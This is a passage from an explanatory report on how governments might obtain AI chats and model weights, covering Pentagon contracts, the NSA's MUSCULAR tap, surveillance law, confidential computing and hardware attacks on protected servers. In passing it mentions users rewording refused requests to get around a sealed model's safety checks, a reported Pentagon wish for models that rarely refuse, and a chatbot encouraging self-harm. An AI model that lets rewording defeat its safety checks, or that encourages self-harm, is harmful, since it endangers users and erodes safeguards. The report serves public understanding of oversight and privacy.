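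OpenAI says it has kept more control. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates and updates the software that checks for misuse, and cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers work with the government. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. These protections are stronger than those Anthropic describes, but they depend on what the cleared researchers are allowed to see. If they found a breach, they might be unable to explain it to the uncleared colleagues and directors who would have to decide whether to end the contract.

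The same secrecy affects people whose data an agency already holds. *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* (2026), by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, argues that an analyst could ask a model to look through Section 702 data for signs of terrorism, avoiding the records and justifications required for a query about an American. It presents no evidence that this happens. A prompt that named an American would probably still count as a query, since the law defines a query as using terms to retrieve Americans' communications, but a prompt that named nobody is harder to classify. If an agency had collected the messages of the man in Nairobi, it could have a model summarise them without the developer knowing.

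### What the contracts disclose

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages about the agreements, many of them heavily redacted.

The contracts give the Pentagon a legal way to obtain some of the developers' know-how. The companies agreed to brief officials on their models' performance, likely trends and the risks of future models. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military operations and threats. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 also lets the company place engineers with military commands. The contract's "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out, and the papers released for Google and xAI have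 no such section.

The documents also include a request for a more compliant model. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract called for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The February contract has the same heading, but the text beneath it is redacted. The Pentagon evidently wanted such a model, but the public evidence does not establish what OpenAI agreed to supply.

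Smaller deals can be harder to trace. The journalist Jack Poulson, who has written about a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, complains that the public can find out less and less about "other transaction" agreements, which are contracts exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules.

### What the developer gets out of it

Defenders of these arrangements can fairly say that no company has to sign. A developer with no classified contracts needs no clearance and faces none of these inspections. One that signs gets revenue and some protection against foreign spies. Its senior manager receives classified reports on threats, like the one Google's Sergey Brin needed a temporary clearance to hear. Its insider-threat programme and background checks may also catch an agent whom an ordinary employer would have hired.

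Part 117 requires a company to guard only classified information, and the weights of a commercial model are usually not classified. A developer could therefore pass every inspection while leaving its main computing cluster poorly defended, although in practice its cleared security staff would probably protect the cluster too.

Refusing is also harder once a company has become a supplier, as Anthropic discovered. The Pentagon has meanwhile made itself less dependent on any one developer. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other companies (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move had already taken more than six months. When several suppliers are on the same networks, a developer has less power to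 stop a use of its model that it objects to, because the agency can give the task to a competitor's model.

A company can ask the government to end its clearance, but it must then return the classified material it holds or dispose of it as instructed. The clearance rules do not require an agency to delete its copy of the company's model. Whether the company gets that copy back depends on a contract that the public, and perhaps most of the company's directors, have never read.

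## Do governments secretly take what they could lawfully demand?

The US government has secretly taken users' data that it could have lawfully demanded at least once. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic between Google's and Yahoo's data centres while both companies were already complying with Section 702 directives. There is no public evidence that any government has secretly taken model weights or source code from its own AI developers. An American agency would struggle to justify this legally, but a British one could apply for a hacking warrant.

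### The tap on Google and Yahoo

The programme's code name was MUSCULAR. Google and Yahoo continually copied accounts between data centres to guard against lost data and slow service. Yahoo sometimes sent a person's entire email archive over the links between its centres, according to the newspaper reports collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post* (2014). An agency that could read these links did not have to get past a data centre's guards, heat-sensitive cameras and identity checks.

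The data on the links was unencrypted. Encryption protected a user's connection only as far as Google's outer servers, which removed it before passing the data on. An NSA sketch marks this point with the words "added and removed here!" EFF thought the companies had probably left the links unencrypted because they regarded private lines as secure.

The tap was at a British-operated site outside the United States, but its exact position is uncertain. Perlroth and Markoff, in *NSA may have tapped data on cables*, reported that people who knew Google's and Yahoo's networks suspected the carriers that owned the fibre, particularly Level 3. Level 3 did not answer directly, but said it gave governments access to customer data only when local law required it. It had bought Global Crossing, the cable company with the 2003 security agreement, and told investors that it was party to a similar agreement.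 So MUSCULAR may have been secret only from Google and Yahoo, and the carrier may have been obeying an order or helping voluntarily.

The same thing can happen to a small company. Ladar Levison told Perlroth and Markoff that he never learned how the FBI had attached its device to Lavabit's network. When he asked the manager of the Dallas building that housed his servers, the manager said he could not discuss it.

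GCHQ copied everything on the links into a temporary store that held three to five days of traffic. NSA software then decoded the companies' internal data formats, discarded material such as web pages indexed by Google's search engine, and kept what the agency wanted. The NSA could supply 100,000 search terms, more than twice as many as it was using under PRISM. An internal tally from January 2013 listed 181,280,466 new records in 30 days. Some showed only who had written to whom and when, while others contained text, audio or video. Nobody has established how many of the records were about Americans.

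NSA director Keith Alexander was on stage at a conference when the story broke, and he responded before reading it. He said the agency had no access to Google's or Yahoo's servers and that breaking into their databases would be illegal. *Reason* pointed out that the story was about the circuits between data centres and had not mentioned breaking into servers or databases. Alexander also said the NSA was "not authorized" to do this and had to go through a court, according to PBS's *Snowden documents reveal that the NSA tapped Google and Yahoo data centers*. But the agency's statement to *The Washington Post* described its targets and privacy rules without denying the tap. The leaked documents are therefore good evidence of what the NSA collected, but much weaker evidence of how it gained access to the cable.

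Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged", and Yahoo said it had given no government access to its data centres. Google was already hurrying to encrypt the links when the newspaper approached it about the tap, and Yahoo announced similar plans within weeks. *NSA Bombshell Shocks Former Spooks* (Harris, Shactman and Hudson, 2013) reported that the revelations could cost American technology companies up to $35 billion in foreign business over three years. This forecast helps to explain why the companies spent money on shutting out their own government.

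### Why an agency might do both

The rules are looser abroad. FISA mostly governs surveillance inside the United States or aimed at Americans. For most other collection, the NSA relies on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 to set out the intelligence agencies' basic powers. No court approves the targets under this order, and the NSA could presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner. Senator Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, acknowledged that Congress did little to oversee such work.

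By contrast, in 2011 a FISA Court judge examined a much smaller NSA programme that collected data from cables on American soil, and found that it violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied using the executive order to get around FISA. John Schindler, a former NSA analyst, told the *Post* that the agency's lawyers looked for every loophole. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agency can choose to collect data where the rules are looser without breaking any of them.

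A tap also yields data in bulk, whereas a Section 702 directive covers only the accounts the government names. MUSCULAR let the NSA look back at what a target had done before anyone suspected him, at least if the data crossed the links again. In a related programme, the NSA collected address books as they crossed the internet. On one day it took 444,743 from Yahoo and 33,697 from Gmail. Google had encrypted all its users' email connections since 2010 and Yahoo had not, which the *Post* suggested might help explain the gap.

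Taking the data secretly also keeps the company from learning whom the agency is watching. If the NSA sends a chatbot developer a directive for the account of the man in Nairobi, some of the developer's staff will know that he is a target. They might tell someone, or a foreign spy might find the request on the company's computers. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2013 that the Chinese hackers who broke into Google had reached a database of US surveillance orders.

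The most important reason for a government to take secretly from AI developers may be that no surveillance law clearly lets an agency demand weights, source code or research notes for its own use. Covert collection gives an agency a second way to get users' chats, but it might be the only way to get weights if the developer refuses to sell.

But an agency caught spying on a company may lose that company's help. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft supplied 98% of what PRISM produced, and an NSA briefing included the line "we need to make sure we don't harm these sources", but the agency was also tapping two of the three companies.

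### What US law says about raiding an American company

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people, and copying files from a private server is almost certainly a search. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the president needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. It left open whether he needs one to wiretap foreign powers and their agents, but an ordinary American developer is neither.

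FISA makes it a crime for an official to carry out electronic surveillance that no statute authorises. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, up from five before April 2024, according to *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. Using information that one has reason to know came from such surveillance is also a crime, so engineers who ran an illegally intercepted model might be guilty too. Law enforcement and investigative officers have a defence if they were acting under a warrant or court order.

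The developer can sue for its actual losses, which for a leading model could be very large, and for punitive damages. But the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that this part of FISA does not allow suits against the government, so the developer would have to find out what individual officials had done and then sue them.

Hacking a company's server is normally an offence under computer-crime law, but U.S. Code's *Title 18* (2015) exempts any "lawfully authorized" activity of an American intelligence agency. The exemption does not itself authorise hacking, so an agency would still need authority from another law. If FISA forbids the operation, the exemption does not apply.

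These penalties depend on the Justice Department being willing to prosecute officials of its own government. It prosecuted none of those who ran the warrantless surveillance programme that began in 2001, which the attorney general had approved. Criminal law is more likely to deter an official acting alone than one backed by a secret legal opinion from the department.

### Weights copied at home and abroad

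Suppose an agency wanted to copy a California developer's weights from a server in Oregon. Intercepting the file on a carrier's cable in the United States would be electronic surveillance under U.S. Code's *Definitions*. Taking it from the server's storage would probably fall under FISA's separate rules on physical searches, since those cover "information" as well as premises and property (OpenJurist's *50 USC 1821*). Both sets of rules require an individual FISA Court order, which the agency could not lawfully get against an American developer unless a foreign state was secretly running the developer.

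Suppose the same developer keeps a copy in Ireland. FISA still applies if the agency deliberately targets the developer and intercepts the file on its way from California, because the law protects a known American in the United States wherever the tap is. A tap that copies everything on the cable could fall outside that rule because it isn't aimed at anyone in particular. But filters like MUSCULAR's would probably discard a weight file unless someone had set them to keep it, and that setting would look very much like targeting.

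A file stored on the Irish server has less protection, because FISA's rules on searches and monitoring devices apply only inside the United States. Until June 2026, another section of FISA barred agencies from targeting an American abroad without a court order in most cases where police at home would need a warrant. U.S. Code's *Other acquisitions targeting United States persons outside the United States* shows that this section was in the same part of the Act as Section 702, so it lapsed at the same time. Most of the debate about the lapse has concerned the powers agencies lost, but Americans also lost this protection. It might not have helped the developer, who is in California, because it covered only Americans who were abroad.

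The remaining limits are Executive Order 12333 and the Constitution. The order requires the attorney general to find probable cause that such an operation is directed against a foreign power or its agent. If he read it honestly, he would have to refuse. But no judge reviews his decision, and a president can change the order without Congress's approval. The Fourth Amendment still protects Americans abroad, though a federal appeals court held in 2008 that searches there must be reasonable but do not require a warrant.

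The NSA could not lawfully avoid these limits by asking GCHQ to take the file, because the order forbids agencies to ask anyone else to do what it prohibits. GCHQ might still take the file on its own initiative and share it. US computer-crime law exempts only American agencies, so GCHQ would not be exempt if it hacked a server in Oregon, but a prosecution would be very unlikely.

### Britain's hacking warrants

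Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives the government a more direct route, an "equipment interference" warrant that lets an intelligence agency hack computers or other devices. A minister issues the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it beforehand or, in urgent cases, review it afterwards. The warrant can cover communications, data about the equipment and "any other information", a phrase broad enough to include model weights and source code.

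The target need not be a suspect or have links to a foreign state. The minister must consider the warrant proportionate, and necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic interests that bear on national security. A minister could argue that GCHQ needed a London developer's model to defend the country against hackers.

The best objection is that the Act itself requires the minister, before issuing a warrant, to consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result. Asking the developer for a copy, or paying for one, is plainly less intrusive than hacking the company. The minister would need a reason for not asking, such as a suspicion that the company's managers were working for another state. A warrant would be easier to justify if GCHQ wanted to find a spy on the developer's staff than if it only wanted the model.

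The Act also allows bulk hacking warrants, but their main purpose must be to obtain information about people overseas. A developer that suspected an intrusion could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, as Apple has over its notice. But Apple knew it had received a notice, whereas the target of a hacking warrant normally isn't told about it.

### Has any government taken its own developers' models?

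Agencies have reportedly taken similar material from foreign companies. In 2014 *Der Spiegel* reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the NSA had broken into the Chinese company Huawei's network and obtained source code for some of its products. In 2015 *The Intercept* reported that American and British spies had stolen encryption keys from Gemalto, a Dutch maker of SIM cards. Gemalto concluded that an attack had probably happened but could not have led to a massive theft of keys. These cases suggest that agencies value code and keys enough to steal them, but neither company had the legal protection that an American developer has against the NSA.

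No case involving a domestic AI developer is known, but this is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose there was a 5% chance that an agency had secretly copied an American model, and a 10% chance that such an operation would have become public by now. Hearing of no case should lower the first estimate only to about 4.5%. The 10% is a guess, but MUSCULAR suggests that the true figure is low. Neither Google nor Yahoo is known to have detected the tap, and the public learned of it only because a contractor leaked the documents.

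A better reason to doubt that agencies secretly take models is that they can buy them, test them before release or run them on a classified network. A model that took months to steal might also be out of date when it arrived. These reasons are weaker for source code and training methods, which developers rarely sell, and for a developer that has refused to supply a model at all.

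## Can a developer build systems so that it has nothing to hand over?

A developer can build a chatbot whose conversations it can't produce in response to an ordinary warrant. Apple, Google and Meta have all launched AI services designed this way. Model weights are different, because a developer needs them to run its business. Even for chats, the protection depends on which software the company approves, and a government may be able to influence that choice.

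### Companies that stopped holding the data

A company can hand over only the data it can access. The messaging service Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only its users' devices can read their messages, and its servers have no access to their contacts, groups or profile names. In 2021 a federal grand jury in California demanded users' names, addresses and correspondence. Signal provided only when each user created their account and when the account last connected. Signal's *Response to Order Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2703(d) & 3512* (2021), which concerned a request from Luxembourg, gives only the same two items.

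Investigators have since learned to ask only for data Signal keeps. Signal (2026) published a subpoena from Washington that listed 37 phone numbers and requested only those two dates. Seven of the numbers had no account and another 24 had no data for the relevant period, so Signal supplied data on six. A gag order initially barred it from mentioning the subpoena for a year, but the ACLU got the order loosened. Signal's *Government Requests* shows that another subpoena from the same court had arrived by November 2026.

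Google used to hold far more location data, and changed its design after police came to rely on it. EFF explains that geofence warrants worked because Google kept its users' location histories in one huge database, called Sensorvault. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

In its brief in the *Chatrie* case, Google (2026) said it had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022. The police never replied to over 2,500 of those objections. One warrant that Google defeated covered more than a thousand people at funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. In December 2023 Google announced that it would move location histories onto users' own phones. By July 2025 it had moved or deleted all the location histories on its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants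 for them.

Police can still seize a suspect's phone and look for location history on it, but they can no longer find an unknown suspect by asking Google who was nearby. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies' lawyers, many of whom used to work at Google, can learn from this. She quotes an essay by Jackie O'Neil, a Harvard law student, who argued that police are dependent on technology companies unless they can compel those companies to retain or organise data. The US government had no clear power to stop Google's change. A British minister might have been able to delay a similar change using powers Parliament added in 2024.

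### Why a chatbot is harder

A chatbot's servers have to process what the user wrote, whereas Signal's servers only relay encrypted messages. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's AI servers, says a large model needs unencrypted access to the request, so complete end-to-end encryption isn't possible.

In principle, a developer could get around this with encryption that lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. For example, if encrypting a number means raising it to a power *e*, then multiplying two encrypted numbers gives (*a*^*e*)(*b*^*e*) = (*ab*)^*e*, which is the encrypted form of their product, so the server multiplies *a* by *b* without seeing either. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to any calculation, but it is very slow. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a modern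 AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these techniques can now handle. It reaches the same conclusion about splitting the work among several companies so that none sees the whole prompt.

The simplest alternative is to run the model on the user's device, so that the prompt never leaves it. But a phone can hold only a fairly small model. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company's more advanced assistants need the computing power of larger models in data centres. For these larger models, companies have turned to confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading it.

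### A private request, step by step

Suppose the man in Nairobi asks a question in Incognito Chat, which Meta launched in May 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that even Meta can't see these conversations. The system underneath is the subject of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a security guide that the company last updated in October 2026. It works roughly like this:

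1. The app obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without showing whose.
2. The app connects through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the man's internet address but can't read his request, and Meta doesn't see his address.
3. The app sends a random number to a protected server, which creates a new pair of encryption keys. The server's AMD processor then signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which software the server is running.
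4. The app checks AMD's signature. It also checks that Cloudflare, an internet company that keeps a log of approved software for Meta, has recorded this version. If either check fails, the app sends nothing.
5. The app encrypts the question so that only the chosen server can read it. The server runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
6. The server keeps nothing once the session ends. If the man asks a follow-up question, his phone has to send the earlier conversation again.

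The attestation includes a fingerprint of the software, which is a number calculated from the whole program that would change if even one character of the program changed. It also includes a fingerprint of the server's new public key, which stops an unprotected machine from passing off a protected server's attestation as its own. Finally, it includes the app's random number, which stops anyone from reusing an old attestation.

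Some information can still leave the protected server. If the model needs current news, it can send up to five search queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long. These pass unencrypted through Meta's ordinary systems to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's name, but a query about an obscure village or a rare illness might still identify the user. Users can turn searching off.

### How Apple's, Google's and Meta's systems differ

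| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips; since 2026 also Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA AI chips |
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device, against a public log | Mainly Google's internal systems | The user's app, against a log kept by Cloudflare |
| What outsiders can inspect | All the software, within 90 days | Published fingerprints of the programs; in 2025 Google planned to let experts inspect attestations | The programs, if Meta accepts them as researchers, but not the models or their standing instructions |

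Google says that nobody except the user can get at the data, "including Google". Anderson and his colleagues, whom Google hired to review the system, found strong protection against a rogue employee, but concluded that the data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". A central Google system called Borg Prime certifies each server, and Google could make it certify an altered server that copied everything users sent. Anderson and his colleagues think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because the company that builds the chips can always build in a way to extract data.

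This is a serious limitation in a dispute with the home state, because a court addresses its order to the whole company, which can tell all the employees who normally check one another to cooperate.

Apple also designs its own chips and approves its own software, so it has much the same power. Its main defence is to make any abuse hard to hide and hard to aim at one person. It promises to publish every version of the software, and users' devices won't send data to a server running anything that isn't in the public log. Requests don't include the user's name, and the equipment that assigns them to servers can't identify who sent them. An outside observer monitors Apple's checks of new servers before they are used.

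In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that at least two independent suppliers must vouch for the software on the most sensitive components. Apple also keeps a ledger of every machine in the fleet. These measures make it harder for one supplier to cheat, but Apple still has the final say over the software.

Meta relies most on outside companies, but its guide leaves out the danger of an attacker colluding with its hardware suppliers. That is reasonable for criminals but less reassuring if the attacker is the US government, since AMD, NVIDIA and Cloudflare are all American companies that could receive orders too. It isn't clear that any law would let the government make all of them help fake an attestation, and there is no public record of it trying.

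Meta describes its log as "a simple log", without the mathematical structure that would let anyone confirm that the history is intact, so users have to trust Cloudflare. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 sections of the log in May and found 30 still in their initial state. That might be harmless if Meta wasn't using those sections, but the log is useful only if Meta keeps it current and outsiders read it.

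The Cross-Border Data Forum, which studies conflicts over access to data, nonetheless treats Incognito Chat as a major change because the protection comes from the system's architecture rather than a contract. A company can break a promise not to read chats without changing anything a user could detect, but to read Incognito chats, Meta would have to change the software or defeat the hardware.

### The hardware attacks of 2025

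In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on protected processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In all three they put a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the others.

The processors encrypted what they stored in memory, but the same data at the same location always produced the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory could recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected, so users' devices would send it their prompts.

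Intel and AMD replied that they had never claimed their designs could resist attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and they announced no general fix. In October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich described a flaw in AMD's protection that someone could exploit just by controlling the server's ordinary software, and AMD did release updates for that flaw.

Physical access is hard for most attackers to get but easier for the home state, whose agents could enter a data centre with a warrant or ask its landlord for help. Meta acknowledges in its guide that neither the memory on its current AI chips nor the links between them are encrypted. It relies partly on the difficulty of tapping such fast connections. Meta also keeps a public list of the processors it has authorised, which should make a key stolen from a machine not on the list useless.

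Even a successful attack on a few servers would be a poor way to watch one person. Suppose an agency had tampered with 10 of a company's 10,000 servers, and the system assigned requests at random. Each question from the man in Nairobi would have a 0.1% chance of reaching a compromised server. If he asked 1,000 questions, there would be a 63% chance that the agency saw at least one. But it would also see thousands of other people's questions, and it wouldn't know which were his unless the text identified him.

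### One order, four services

Suppose a US judge issues a warrant on 1 December for all the man's chats since September and everything else the company knows about him. He used the chatbot on 10 October, 20 November and 30 November. What the company can hand over depends on how the service works.

| Type of service | Past chats | Other records | Future chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps logs | All three | Name, email address, payments and logins | Easy to record |
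| Deletes after 30 days | 20 and 30 November | The same | Easy to record |
| Confidential computing | None | Account and payment details, but no way to match requests to him | Only by changing the servers' software or his app |
| Runs on his device | None | Perhaps a record of the download or purchase | Only by changing the software on his device |

Deleting chats after 30 days protects users less than it seems to. If investigators had asked the company on 5 November to preserve the account, it would have had to keep the October chat while they applied for a warrant. A court can also suspend deletion for everyone. In May 2025 the judge in a copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The order applied to new chats until late September.

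With confidential computing, the company can disclose who has an account but not what that person asked. Government agents would have to search the user's phone, and they might find nothing there, because an Incognito session disappears when the user closes the app or locks the phone. An assistant that runs entirely on the phone leaves less data with the company, but it may save its history on the phone, leaving more for anyone who seizes and unlocks it.

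### Why weights are different

A developer can run its service without keeping users' old chats, but not without its models. To answer a question, it has to load a model's weights onto a machine in usable form, and a large service does this on thousands of machines at once. The developer can still make the weights harder to take.

The most common precaution is to require several people to approve any copying. A stricter version splits the key that decrypts the stored weights. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company picks another number at random, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The results are 10, 2 and 5, and three employees each receive one of them along with its *x*. Any two employees can combine their numbers to work out the formula and recover the 7. One employee alone learns nothing about the key, because every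 possible key remains equally likely. Real keys are much larger, but the method is the same.

This works well against a thief or a single disloyal employee, but less well against a court, which can order the company to tell two of the three employees to combine their numbers. Still, more people learn of the demand, and one of them may insist on seeing a lawyer or resign. A gag order can stop them from telling the public. A developer that needs six people to release a model would find it harder to hide an arrangement from its own staff than the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK did.

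A developer might put the keyholders in different countries, for example one each in San Francisco, London and Zurich. If they all work for the company, an American judge will probably conclude that it controls the key. If the London and Zurich keyholders are independent and free to refuse, the company can't be sure of unlocking its own model. The US government might even cause the same problem by accident, since an order like its June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which also covered foreign employees, could exclude two of the three keyholders.

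Splitting the key also protects only the stored copy, so the government could still demand a copy from the machines running the model. Confidential computing helps if someone else owns those machines. A developer can encrypt its weights so that only a protected server running approved software can open them, which should stop a cloud company or a government administrator from simply copying the files. But the developer decides which software to approve, so a court could order it to approve a program that exports the weights.

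Some developers also limit how fast data can leave their networks. At 100 million bits a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours to copy. This gives security staff time to notice a theft, but a company complying with an order can lift the limit.

The practical value of these measures is delay, which may give the company time to go to a judge before a copy exists.

### What the government could order instead

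A government that can't get chats from a sealed system could try to change the system, most directly by making the company release new software. If Apple added a program that copied certain requests, it would have to put the new version in the public log and publish the software within 90 days. Researchers could then examine it, though they might not recognise a deliberate flaw that looked like an ordinary mistake. The government might object that publishing the software would reveal a secret order. If it made Apple leave the new version out of the log, users' devices would not connect until Apple changed their software too.

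An altered app on one person's phone would be a bigger threat. The app sees the question before encrypting it and also checks the attestation. A version that sent a second copy of the question to the police would defeat the system's protection for that user without touching a protected server. Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses might not prevent this, because it exempts an update to a particular person's device. No US appeals court has decided whether a judge can order such an update.

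The government could also forbid the design itself, as British ministers have shown with Apple's Advanced Data Protection, which new British customers can't turn on. American law gives officials no equally clear power, so they would probably have to rely on the All Writs Act or ask Congress for a new law.

A US judge normally can't hold a company in civil contempt if it is unable to comply. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court treated present inability as a defence but expected the person claiming it to produce evidence. A company whose software is open to inspection can provide that evidence more easily than one that only says it keeps no logs. A company is generally free to set a short deletion period before it hears of an investigation, but if it deletes a chat to obstruct a federal investigation, the people responsible can go to prison for up to 20 years.

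### What the developer can no longer see

A company that can't read chats can't study them for signs of misuse, but it can still have software check them automatically. In Google's system, a safety filter runs inside the protected servers and examines each answer before the user gets it. Meta says its model will refuse harmful or illegal requests, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. Quartz (2026) reports that the model will decline or redirect some lines of questioning.

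Nobody at the company learns who made a request. Meta's design even hides the amount of data passing between the model and its safety checks, in case staff could infer the result of the checks from it. A user whose request the model refuses can reword it and try again, and the company can't detect the repeated attempts because the servers keep no record of earlier ones. Anthropic needed to look at activity on its service to find the Chinese hacking group it banned in 2025. OpenAI likewise needs to see what users upload or write to report child exploitation.

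Google's system can send the company anonymous statistics, which might show that attempts to make weapons are increasing but not who is behind the attempts. A developer could go further and let the protected software release suspicious chats to human reviewers. That would restore some monitoring, but a government could then ask the developer to expand what the software releases, as reportedly happened with Yahoo's email filters.

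Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that he thinks questions to an AI should stay private, but he worries about accountability if the AI leads someone astray. If a chatbot encouraged a user to hurt himself and the conversation then vanished, his family would have little evidence against the company.

### The police objection and the engineers' reply

Police and prosecutors object that sealed systems keep evidence from them even when they have a lawful warrant. In 2019 William Barr, then the US attorney general, criticised "warrant-proof" encryption and argued that a small loss of security in consumer products was worth accepting to let police investigate serious crimes. In the Maine case, OpenAI could find the suspect's account only because it had kept the text of his prompts, so agents would have had to find him another way if the service had been sealed.

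In one respect, the objection is stronger for chatbots than for messaging. When two people exchange encrypted messages, police can sometimes get a copy from the person at the other end, but a chatbot conversation has no other person in it. If neither the company nor the user's phone keeps a record, there may be no copy left.

Engineers have answered similar objections for decades. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen computer scientists and security experts argued that giving police special access makes systems more complicated, and so more likely to contain flaws. They also argued that it attracts hackers and similar demands from other governments. The Chinese break-in to American telephone networks later strengthened their case.

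Some of this applies less well to AI. The protected server already holds the prompt in readable form, so police access would require different software but not weaker encryption. The engineers' argument about targeting is stronger. Requests reach the servers in these systems without the user's identity. To pick out the man in Nairobi, the company would have to attach identities to everyone's requests or search all of them for words he might use, so an order about one suspect would reduce privacy for every user. Altering only his app would avoid that, but users would have less reason to install security updates if any update might be a police tool.

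Meta's earlier private features used small models for jobs such as summarising messages, but its Incognito Chat uses a newer and larger one. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with a 30-day retention rule for Fable, one of its most capable models. The more damage a model could do in the wrong hands, the more reason its developer has to keep records, even though the government can obtain them with a warrant.
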